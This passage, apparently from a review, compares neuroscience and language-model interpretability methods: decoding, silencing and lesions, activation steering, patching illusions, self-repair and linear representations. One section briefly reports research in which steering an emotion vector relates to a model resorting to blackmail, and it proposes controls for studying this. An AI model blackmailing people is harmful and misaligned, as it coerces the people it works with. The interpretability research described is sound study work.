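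The two results are compatible if the information helps the model predict ordinary text but not answer Xun's questions. Parts of speech help predict almost any next word, so training should favor using them. However, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of very small changes and did not intervene on the model, so their results are only indirect evidence that the model uses the information.

### A decoded direction that changed the output

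In some cases, a direction that distinguishes two conditions also gives a researcher nearly complete control. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) studied how small open models choose which language to write in. He recorded their activations on 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in English and one in another language. He then found the main directions of variation in each layer and picked the one that best separated the two languages, without training a classifier.

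Adding this direction to layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made an English prompt produce text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. Steering a Chinese prompt in the opposite direction reduced the proportion of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while random directions left it at 86.6%. The method also worked between English and Spanish, so it didn't depend on switching to a different script. Llama-3.2-1B had refused a harmful request in Spanish, and after steering it refused in English, so the intervention changed the language without changing whether the model refused.

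These pushes were five times the average difference between the two languages, although in some layers two or three times was enough. The direction was less clearly necessary. Removing it from the early or middle layers of Qwen had no effect on its Chinese output. Removing it from the last layer reduced the proportion of Chinese characters to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote in English instead. A researcher who had removed the direction only from the middle layers would have concluded that the model didn't use it.

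Gurnee and colleagues' swap of Spanish for French changed the language that Claude named but not the one it wrote in. Evidently, a model can represent a language as a topic separately from the language it is writing in. Both can be decodable from the same text, and a probe trained to detect "Spanish" might rely on either, which is why the same label can give such different results.

### From a successful decoder to a test of use

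How much a successful decoder should raise a researcher's confidence that the information is used depends on how often decoding would succeed anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid \text{decoded})}{P(\text{unused} \mid \text{decoded})} = \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})} \times \frac{P(\text{decoded} \mid \text{used})}{P(\text{decoded} \mid \text{unused})}$$

In a large language model, the last ratio is often close to 1, because probes can recover a lot of information that the model doesn't use in a given task. The ratio is higher when the decoding result would be unlikely if the information were unused. For example, a linear decoder might work on a later layer but fail on the input, or it might make its errors on the same trials as the animal.

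Decoding is better evidence that information is present, and usable if the decoder is simple, than that the brain or network uses it. Decoding can also help researchers decide where to intervene, as the overlap in the truth-probe study suggests.

For LIP, the most informative experiment would silence the area in both hemispheres at once, to avoid merely producing a preference for one side. The silencing would be brief and limited to a random minority of trials, so that the monkey had little chance to adapt. Silencing LIP halfway through the motion should make the earlier pulses matter less to the choice if LIP holds the running total, but not if it only receives a copy of a total held elsewhere. The experiment would be difficult because the relevant neurons are spread over many millimetres of folded cortex.

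The corresponding test in a network is much easier. A researcher can use an interchange intervention to swap the part of the activation that seems to hold the information. Changing the activation by the same amount along random directions controls for general disruption. If the predicted change doesn't occur, the researcher can erase the information from every layer, in case the swap missed another copy. In Xun's models, the researcher would swap along the difference between the average activations for the possible answers, not along the probe's weights. If the answers stayed the same after both the swap and the erasure, that would be much stronger evidence that the models don't use what the probes detect.

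## Does an intervention reveal the normal code or create an abnormal state?

An intervention can show that some activity affects behaviour, but it also puts the brain or network into a new state. If that state never occurs in normal operation, the resulting behaviour may reveal little about how the system usually works. Silencing an area can exaggerate its role or hide it, as with the monkeys that learned to manage without LIP.

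### A skill that survives destruction but not silencing

Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard University trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements, and rats could still perform theirs after the researchers destroyed their motor cortex. But *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that injecting muscimol into a much smaller part of the same area severely disrupted the skill in five trained rats. One of these rats later had its motor cortex destroyed and, ten days after the operation, performed as well as before. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the group found the discrepancy by chance, after an injection accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex.

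Exciting the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, although the same light did not make resting rats move. The rats with lesions did not practice the task before their next test, so they can't have relearned it as Jeurissen's monkeys seem to have.

To find out what had changed, the team studied zebra finches, because researchers know much more about the circuit that produces their songs. In these birds, an area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds that had lost Nif on both sides sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif and usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as those of birds without an HVC. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage of the drug into HVC probably doesn't explain the unstructured songs.

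The researchers then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost most of it, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The birds' first songs were partly degraded, and HVC's activity during them was very different from before. The song was reliably normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity was too by the third.

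Otchy and colleagues explain this with a model in which HVC is a chain of neuron groups, each exciting the next. Suppose each neuron fires when its input exceeds 10, and gets 8 from the previous group and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, the input is 8, so the chain stops and the song breaks off. If the neurons then lower their thresholds to 7, as neurons often do after losing input, the chain runs again. In this model, HVC needs Nif to keep it excitable, but Nif supplies no information about the song. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* distinguishes this permissive role from an instructive one, in which a region does supply information, but silencing a region isn't enough to distinguish them.

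The evidence for this explanation is good in finches, where the team recorded the downstream area. In rats the explanation is an inference, because nobody has identified the circuits that store the lever-pressing skill.

Permanent lesions do not always give the right answer either. *Methods matter*, a comparison of the two techniques, describes how monkeys recover from losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, each of which can trigger eye movements, but not from losing both. Recovery therefore shows what the rest of the brain can do without an area, which may not be what it does when the area is intact. Recovered behaviour may even come from an altered circuit. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), Torok, Luebbert and colleagues permanently silenced some inhibitory neurons in the song circuit of finches. The birds'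 songs were badly disturbed for about two months and then recovered, although the circuit's activity had only partly returned to normal.

The same doubt applies to the large effect of silencing MT in Katz's monkeys, since suddenly silencing MT could have disrupted the areas it excites. It applies much less to Salzman's results, because the current shifted choices in a predicted direction.

### Compensation during the experiment

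A brain can also compensate within a fraction of a second. In 2016, Nuo Li, Kayvon Daie and colleagues trained mice to remember for about a second whether to lick left or right. During this delay, activity in the premotor cortex predicts the choice. Early in the delay, they used light to silence this area on one side of the brain. When the light went off, the activity quickly returned to the course it would otherwise have taken, and the mice still mostly chose correctly. The information about the choice didn't come back when both sides were silenced, so the intact side had evidently restored it after one-sided silencing.

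Suppressing one side of a brain area may also change what the intact side encodes. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports that suppressing one side of a frontal motor area impaired eye movements in one direction, and that the other side then came to encode that direction. Recordings made during the suppression would therefore misrepresent what the intact side normally encodes.

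Adding activity also makes other neurons react. In *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, Kang, Babola and Kanold (2025) chose five neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex that preferred the same pitch, and activated them with light whenever the mouse heard a tone at that pitch. About 72% of the targeted cells responded more strongly than before. Other cells with the same preference responded less to the tone from the first trial onwards, even after the stimulation had ended. Cells that preferred a different pitch didn't change in this way. Repeating a tone weakens responses even without stimulation, so the researchers compared these results with sessions in which the laser was off.

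Kang and colleagues conclude that the network keeps its total activity constant, but their evidence for an exact balance is weaker than their evidence for the drop in similarly tuned cells. They found no significant difference in total activity between conditions, but the extra activity of five cells among the dozens that respond to sound might have been too small to detect even without compensation. The drop still complicates the writing test, as suppression did in Ogando's V1 experiments, because stimulation increases the evidence for a pitch from the stimulated cells while reducing the evidence from similarly tuned cells.

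### Patterns that a brain can readily produce

Neurons share inputs and excite or inhibit one another, so a population produces only a small fraction of the responses that would be possible if every neuron varied independently. The set of responses it produces in normal operation is called its activity manifold.

In 2014, Patrick Sadtler, Aaron Batista and colleagues tested whether this set reflects a real limit on the brain. They used a brain-computer interface, in which a decoder turns recorded activity into the movement of a cursor. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that such a system has an advantage because the recorded neurons are the only input and the decoder completely defines how they control the cursor. The team recorded from monkeys' motor cortex, estimated the manifold, and then changed the decoder in one of two ways.

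An example with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose their activity, measured from baseline, is always equal, so the population response is $(z, z)$ for some number $z$.

| Mapping | Cursor speed | Speed for the response (3, 3) | What the monkey has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | r₁ + r₂ | 6 | Nothing new |
| Changed within the manifold | −(r₁ + r₂) | −6 | To use familiar patterns for different movements |
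| Changed to lie outside the manifold | r₁ − r₂ | 0 | To produce patterns in which the neurons differ |

The mappings in the experiment were less extreme, and the monkeys had some control of the cursor from the start. They usually learned a within-manifold mapping in a few hours, but made much less progress with an outside-manifold one. But Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn some outside-manifold mappings over several days by producing new patterns of activity.

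A measured manifold also depends on what the animal was doing. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that most experiments use simple tasks, which may make activity look more restricted than it is. An activity pattern that never occurs while a monkey moves a cursor might be common when the monkey climbs.

In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) argue that perturbations should induce activity patterns that lie on the manifold of the population under study, meaning the set of patterns it normally produces. They imagine a Martian who can move every atom in a clock. The Martian would learn very little about how the clock works by moving atoms at random, but a lot by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps its atoms in their usual positions relative to one another.

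No experimenter can impose a natural activity pattern on the whole brain at once. Suppose three neurons always fire equally, and an experimenter sets two of them to 8 while the third stays at 3. The pair's response, (8, 8), is natural, but the full pattern, (8, 8, 3), never occurs naturally. Jazayeri and Afraz accept this because any intervention on a subset of neurons breaks that subset's usual relation to the others. The practical question is how the other neurons respond. In Shin's experiment, activating illusory-contour neurons moved the rest of V1 into a pattern resembling its response to a real image, as if the third neuron had risen from 3 to 7. This makes it more likely that the experiment engaged normal processing.

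An intervention can produce a natural state in an unnatural way. Activity usually moves along the manifold in particular directions, so *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* proposes distinguishing perturbations that follow the usual dynamics from those that don't.

Unnatural perturbations can still be useful. Vinograd's team pushed activity off the line attractor to see whether it would return. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* simulated brief pushes to network activity in directions that did not encode the choice, and found that such activity can still drive decisions. Perturbations that stay on the manifold are therefore good for finding out what a natural pattern does, but they can miss other activity that influences behaviour.

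### Self-repair in language models

A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a text, so it can't adjust its thresholds the way HVC neurons do, but it can still compensate for an ablation. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found that a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) copied "Mary" to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads copied the name instead, and the model's preference for "Mary" fell only slightly.

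Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that such self-repair is common. When they ablated one attention layer, later layers often compensated for part of the damage. This happened even in a model trained without randomly switching off units, a technique that teaches networks to cope with missing units.

Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda traced part of it in 2024 to the step that rescales the model's final vector before the model computes its output. Suppose this vector is (4, 3), the first number supports the right answer, and one head contributed 3 of the 4. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives the answer a score of 0.8. Without the head, the vector is (1, 3), its length is 3.16 and the score is 0.32. If the length had stayed at 5, the score would have been 0.2, so rescaling restored about a fifth of the 0.6 that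 the ablation removed.

Researchers can measure self-repair by ablating a component twice, first with the later layers free to respond and then with them frozen at their original values. In the example, the head's contribution to the score is 0.48 with the divisor free and 0.6 with it frozen. Neuroscientists can't freeze the rest of a brain, so they have no equivalent of this control.

### Patching through a silent channel

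Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described the reverse problem, in which a patch can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use the patched direction.

Take an activation $h = (a, b)$. The value $a$ is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $b$, but $b$ is 0 for every normal input. The network gets the feature to its output by some other route. Patching either number alone does nothing, because nothing reads $a$ and the value of $b$ is the same in every input. Now patch along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a source with the feature, (1, 0), into a base without it, (−1, 0):

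$$h' = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + vv^{T}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The patch has turned a difference in $a$ into a change in $b$. This shifts the output towards "present", but through a channel that is silent in normal operation. A researcher who didn't know this would naturally conclude that $v$ encodes the feature.

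Methods that search for effective directions are especially likely to find such cases. If $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the patch changes $b$ by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45°, so distributed alignment search would find the misleading direction in this network. Makelov's team called the result an interpretability illusion and reported examples in real language models, including one in the task with Mary and John.

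Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, replied in 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also meet it. A test based on it could therefore reject explanations that Makelov's team would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the method.

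Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how to recognise the problem in a trained model, where few directions are completely unread or completely silent. Two checks would expose the problem in the example. The first is to patch only the part that later layers read, which has no effect because $b$ is 0 in both the source and the base. The second is to compare the patched value of $b$, which is 1, with the range that $b$ takes on normal inputs. It lies outside that range. In a real model, the results of both checks are a matter of degree, so the kind of disagreement that Wu's team raised remains possible.

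### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

Silent channels are one example of how interventions can create abnormal activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* compared natural and edited activations for three common methods: adding the difference between average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations outside the distribution of natural activations.

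It is often impossible to intervene without creating an abnormal state. For example, suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius $r$ centred at the origin, so that $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about 1.41 times as far from the centre as the farthest normal activation.

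Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $n$ with $Wn = 0$ leaves the product unchanged. The departure may also be harmless if the edit changes a number's size but not its sign, and later layers depend only on the sign.

The paper also constructs a harmful case. A small network answers A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two typical inputs. The researcher takes the average activation for A, subtracts the average for B, and adds the difference to each B activation.

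| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the answer A, but the first works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The intervention looks perfect if we only count changed answers, but recording the hidden units reveals the difference between the two edits.

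An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the edited activation still gives A in most contexts, but gives a third answer, C, when combined with a context signal too weak to produce C by itself. Testing every context is impossible in a large model.

To reduce the problem, the researchers added a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty keeps each edited activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language model with seven billion weights, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In artificial data, subspaces found with the penalty also worked better on new classes. They note that edited activations closer to normal may still involve silent units becoming active.

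Averages are also an imperfect standard of normality, because a point halfway between two normal states may not be normal itself. In the network above, the average of the two A activations leaves all three units at zero, so the network would answer B.

### Steering in a straight line or along the manifold

Steering depends on such halfway points. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The average activations for the seven answers lay in order around a loop. The researchers then moved the activation gradually from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the loop.

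If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is much closer than any other. A path along the loop would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. In the model, moving along the loop changed the most probable answer from each day to the next. Moving along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made words that aren't days more probable than any single day.

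The researchers also measured how far the model's answers strayed from the mixtures of probabilities it gives without steering. For days of the week, the total deviation was 0.34 along the loop and 0.93 along the straight line. Across four tasks (days, months, letters and ages), straight-line steering deviated about 2.8 times as much.

Part of this result was predictable, since the curved path runs through average activations from real questions. The team's reverse test is more informative. They started from a natural sequence of answers and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the paths to follow the loop. The resulting paths were much closer to the loop than straight lines were. For days of the week, the paths scored 0.77 and the straight lines 0.42, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, the researchers searched only the main dimensions of the space in which they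 had fitted the loop, which would have made a close match more likely.

Straight-line steering is still useful to a researcher who only wants the model to say "Thursday", because both paths end at the same point. But these results matter for claims about what intermediate amounts of steering mean, since an activation halfway between Monday and Thursday is not a weaker version of Thursday.

### When the natural activation has no effect

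If steering works by recreating the state the model normally uses, inserting the natural activation should work as well. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over many examples of a task. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The control version shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task.

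The researchers tried to restore the right answer on shuffled prompts. As a reference, they patched in activations from the correct prompt at the last position, in the chosen layer and every later layer. The table lists the other effects as fractions of the effect of this reference patch.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
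| Function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so it didn't work by recreating the natural activation at that layer.

In Llama, four other directions of the same length had almost no effect or made the right answer less likely, so the direction of the push mattered. In Qwen, three directions built from other prompts or another task worked slightly better than the function vector (0.61 to 0.67), while a random direction scored 0.18. Comparing Qwen's vector only with random directions would have made it look much more specific than it was.

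The natural activation may have failed simply because it was inserted at only one layer. Later layers can still take in the shuffled examples from earlier positions, and may overwrite the correct activation. The model's normal state for the task may be spread over several layers and positions. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there.

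In the same paper, an edit did change the value the model used in its next computation. The researchers trained models to track a hidden bit that changed with each move in a sequence, and to write down the state after every move. They flipped the bit in the model's activation without changing the written text. A model that uses the edited bit should get its next state by applying the next move to the flipped value. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit hadn't simply inserted an answer.

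### Controls that would settle a case

The steering vectors in Sofroniew's experiments on desperation and blackmail were small compared with a typical activation. The right comparison is with the natural variation along the same direction, and the vectors may have been large by that measure. For a decisive test, a researcher could measure how active the "desperate" vector is in unsteered runs with and without blackmail, then set its activity in each kind of run to the level typical of the other. If natural desperation contributes to blackmail, these changes should affect how often blackmail occurs.

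She would also need to make edits of the same size along random directions and other emotion vectors. Qwen's results show that random directions alone can be too easy a comparison.

The best protection against a silent channel is to predict what happens between the edit and the output. Before steering, the researcher would look at unsteered runs and find activity after the edit point that distinguishes runs with blackmail from those without. The edit should produce that activity, and holding the activity at its usual value should remove most of the edit's effect on behaviour. If the edit works without the expected activity, as in the first row of edits to the A-and-B network, it controls the model through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

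For brains, the equivalent is to stimulate neurons at rates they reach during normal behaviour, stimulate equally large groups of differently tuned neurons as a control, and record from the areas that receive their signals. When the experiment silences neurons instead, those recordings should show whether the downstream areas have lost only the information in question or, like HVC without Nif, can no longer work at all.

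## Is information carried by single units, directions or curved surfaces?

Before running any of these controls, a researcher has to decide whether to change single neurons or units, a direction that runs through many of them, or a position along a curve. Each choice assumes something about how the system carries information. If the assumption is wrong, the intervention may do nothing or have unexpected side effects, even if the system uses that information.

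### Barlow's neuron doctrine

The physiologist Horace Barlow made the classic case for single neurons in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), where he set out five "speculative dogmas". The first is that the nervous system should be studied at the level of cells, because behaviour depends on how they interact. The second is that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature (the pattern that makes it fire) to recurring patterns in what the animal senses. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as "the events symbolized by a word". The fifth is that faster firing means greater certainty that the trigger feature is present.

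Barlow proposed that a few active neurons together represent a scene, much as a few words can describe one, rather than each scene having its own neuron. If only one of 100 neurons can be active at a time, they can represent 100 things, but if three are active at once, there are 161,700 possible combinations.

According to Barlow's fifth dogma, when the visual neuron that prefers 90° fires 8 spikes per second, it signals moderate certainty that the stripes are at 90°. A population decoder instead treats that rate as evidence that they are at 60° or 120°.

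The frog neurons that respond to small dark moving spots fit Barlow's doctrine well, but the motor cortex fits it badly, because most of the neurons that Georgopoulos recorded there changed their firing for most directions of reach. Barlow was writing about sensation, though, so neurons with no obvious trigger feature were the more serious challenge.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of a task's features, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. These neurons are hard to label, but they can make it possible to solve a task that can't be solved using only neurons with simple preferences.

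Suppose an animal gets a reward for a blue square or a green diamond, but not for a blue diamond or a green square. Let $x_1$ be 1 for blue and 0 for green, and $x_2$ be 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square. The reward comes when exactly one of these is 1, a rule known as exclusive-or. If one neuron's activity is $x_1$ and another's is $x_2$, no linear readout of the two can respond to only the rewarded shapes. Such a readout responds when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ exceeds some threshold $\theta$. It must not respond to the green square, so $\theta \ge 0$. It must respond to the blue square and the green diamond, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta$, so it also responds to the blue diamond.

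Adding a third neuron that fires only for the blue diamond solves the problem:

| Stimulus | x₁ | x₂ | Combination neuron, x₁x₂ | Readout, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Green diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to sort the four stimuli into "yes" and "no". A linear readout of the first two neurons can produce 14 of them, and adding the third neuron makes the other two possible. The gap grows quickly with more features. Three features give eight stimuli and 256 ways to sort them, but a linear readout of three simple neurons can produce only 104 of them.

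The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron whose activity is $3x_1 + 2x_2$ responds to both colour and shape, but it doesn't help the readout, which could already compute that sum from $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Each aspect of the task could still be decoded from the population even without neurons individually selective for it. This is possible because signals can jointly carry information that none carries alone. In the Othello network, for example, the "mine or theirs" label and whose turn it was together revealed a disc's colour, but neither did by itself. Neurons that fail a test for selectivity may also have weak preferences that add up across the population.

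The monkeys' mistakes link the mixing to behaviour. On error trials, linear decoders could separate fewer of the possible groupings of task conditions, which is consistent with the monkeys relying on the variety of combinations. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to choose which way to turn for a reward. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region at the back of the brain involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials than on correct ones. The mice took about as long to finish both kinds of trial, so they probably hadn't just stopped paying attention. Both results come from recordings, and neither experiment removed the mixed responses to see whether errors followed.

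Mixed selectivity is closer to Barlow's view than it first appears. The third neuron in the table responds to a combination of features, but it still has a trigger feature, the blue diamond. The two views differ on whether most combinations that neurons respond to mean something to the animal, and on whether few or many neurons are active at once.

### How learning changes the mixture

The answer may depend on how long the animal has been doing the task. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two macaques, starting with their first session on the colour-and-shape task just described. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. Their learning was evident because they looked away more often on trials that would not be rewarded.

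Early in learning, a linear decoder could recover colour, shape and their combination, and the neurons' preferences seemed randomly scattered. By the last stage, decoding of colour and shape had become worse, while decoding of the rewarded combination had held steady. Decoding of the shapes' width, which never predicted the reward, also became worse. The researchers tested decoding on all 35 ways of splitting the eight stimuli into two equal groups. Average accuracy across these splits fell, so the population had become less versatile.

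In exchange, it generalised better. The team introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rules as blue and green. At first, a neuron's preference between the old colours did not reliably predict its preference between the new ones (correlation −0.15, not significantly different from zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other. The rule in force was equally decodable throughout, so the format of the information had changed, not the amount.

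Wójcik and colleagues show mathematically that neurons selective only for the rewarded combination solve the task with the least total firing. This resembles Barlow's second dogma, although he proposed that the brain minimises the number of active neurons rather than their total firing. The prefrontal cortex may therefore fit his description better after extensive practice on a task than at the start of learning.

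Their results seem to conflict with those of Rigotti's team, who found that a wide variety of responses accompanied good performance. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys faced one complete task from the first day, whereas other laboratories often teach a task in parts or make features relevant only some of the time, which makes it useful for the brain to keep encoding everything. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers also moved their electrodes between sessions, so they compared different neurons at different stages and did not track changes in any single neuron.

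### Selective units and important units

Researchers studying artificial networks had a similar argument. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early work found units in image-recognition networks that responded to recognisable objects, which suggested that these units did the recognising. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity was sometimes a poor predictor of how much the unit mattered to the network's performance. But in 2020, David Bau and colleagues found that manipulating some units with a clear meaning did affect the network's behaviour.

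These findings are compatible because selectivity describes what drives a unit, while importance depends on what the unit drives. Three invented units in a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories show how the two can come apart:

| Unit | Responds to | Effect on later layers | Damage from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only dogs | None | None |
| B | Many unrelated things | Supports hundreds of categories | Errors in hundreds of categories |
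| C | Only buses | Supports "bus" | Errors on buses |

Units A and C are equally selective, but of the two, only C matters for classification. A unit's importance is usually measured by how much overall accuracy falls when it is removed. If removing C makes the network misclassify every bus, that fall is still at most a tenth of a percentage point, assuming the categories are equally common. Removing unit B, which isn't selective at all, lowers overall accuracy the most. Across a whole network, selectivity could therefore predict the overall loss of accuracy poorly, even though an experimenter who removed C and measured accuracy on buses would find a large and specific effect.

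Whether single units deserve special attention also depends on where in a network one looks. An ordinary unit applies a nonlinear function to its own sum, so its value is a distinct step in the computation. The numbers in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers share, have much less claim to be natural pieces. If a later layer multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, one can rotate $x$ by any rotation $R$ and undo the rotation in the weights:

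$$Wx = (WR^{T})(Rx)$$

The result is the same, though every individual number has changed. Neurons are more like ordinary units. Each has its own threshold and sends its own spikes, so the brain could not replace neurons with rotated mixtures of them without consequences.

### Concepts as directions

For the residual stream, many researchers assume that concepts are directions. On this view, if $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$, one can write

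$$h(c) = \alpha_f(c)\,d_f + \eta(c)$$

where $d_f$ is a fixed direction for the concept $f$, $\alpha_f(c)$ is how strongly the context expresses it, and $\eta(c)$ is everything else. A phrase such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" and the word "France" should then both add to the activation along the same direction. The view explains why linear probes work so often, and why steering along one direction can have a recognisable effect in many contexts.

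It does not explain why a highly nonlinear network should organise itself this way. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) offers an explanation based on the network's architecture. A transformer's output layer takes weighted sums of the final activation, and attention also moves information between positions with a linear map. Suppose a later stage reads a concept through such a map as $w_f^{T}h(c)$, where $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$. Any two contexts that express the concept equally must then give the same value, so their activations can differ only in directions at right angles to $w_f$.

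The derivation is correct, but it assumes much of what needs explaining, because Saurez and colleagues define the features that their theorem covers as ones that a linear map can recover. The theorem therefore establishes what follows if a concept is linearly readable, not that concepts have to be. Also, $w_f$ can differ from the direction along which the concept changes the activation, since a decoder's weights also depend on which other signals it must ignore. Each layer also contains nonlinear units, which could in principle extract concepts from more complicated formats. Yibo Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead attribute linear structure to the way networks learn to predict the next token.

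An experiment by Saurez and colleagues gives their explanation some independent support. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe trained on the same activations reached only about 20%, compared with 1% expected by chance. In some runs, the network instead arranged the numbers around a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

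So a network whose output layer doesn't need a linear format may not develop one. Finding a linear format is less informative when the network gives correct answers through a linear output layer. That layer is already a successful linear decoder, so the network's last activation almost has to be linearly readable. It is harder to explain why linear probes also work in middle layers, for concepts that the network never outputs.

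The team also tested whether the activations for a concept's name give the concept's direction. They compared phrases that implied a country with the activations for five country names, without training a classifier. In Llama 3 8B, the closest match was right 83% of the time, and a similar test with six emotions was right 52% of the time. These results are good for a method that uses no labelled examples, but each figure is inflated because it comes from the best of the model's roughly 1,000 attention heads. In the smallest version of GPT-2, even the best head matched quotations to the right author only 20% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six candidates.

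### Variables that lie on curves

The numbers around a circle show that a linear probe can succeed even though the variable doesn't lie along a straight line. Place each value $\theta$ at the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A probe for one particular value $\theta_0$ can use the weights $(\cos\theta_0, \sin\theta_0)$, which give

$$\cos\theta_0\cos\theta + \sin\theta_0\sin\theta = \cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

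This is largest when $\theta = \theta_0$, so every value has a direction that detects it, but no single direction measures $\theta$. The direction that best separates 0° from 10° is at right angles to the one that best separates 90° from 100°, so a probe trained on the first pair cannot separate the second. The same limit applies in the visual cortex, because its average response to stripes travels around a closed loop as the stripes turn.

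Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that a language model represents some quantities along curves that aren't cyclic. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution, so its activations had to reflect both the mean and the standard deviation. The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and separately varied the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500. In each case, the activations followed a smooth but strongly curved path.

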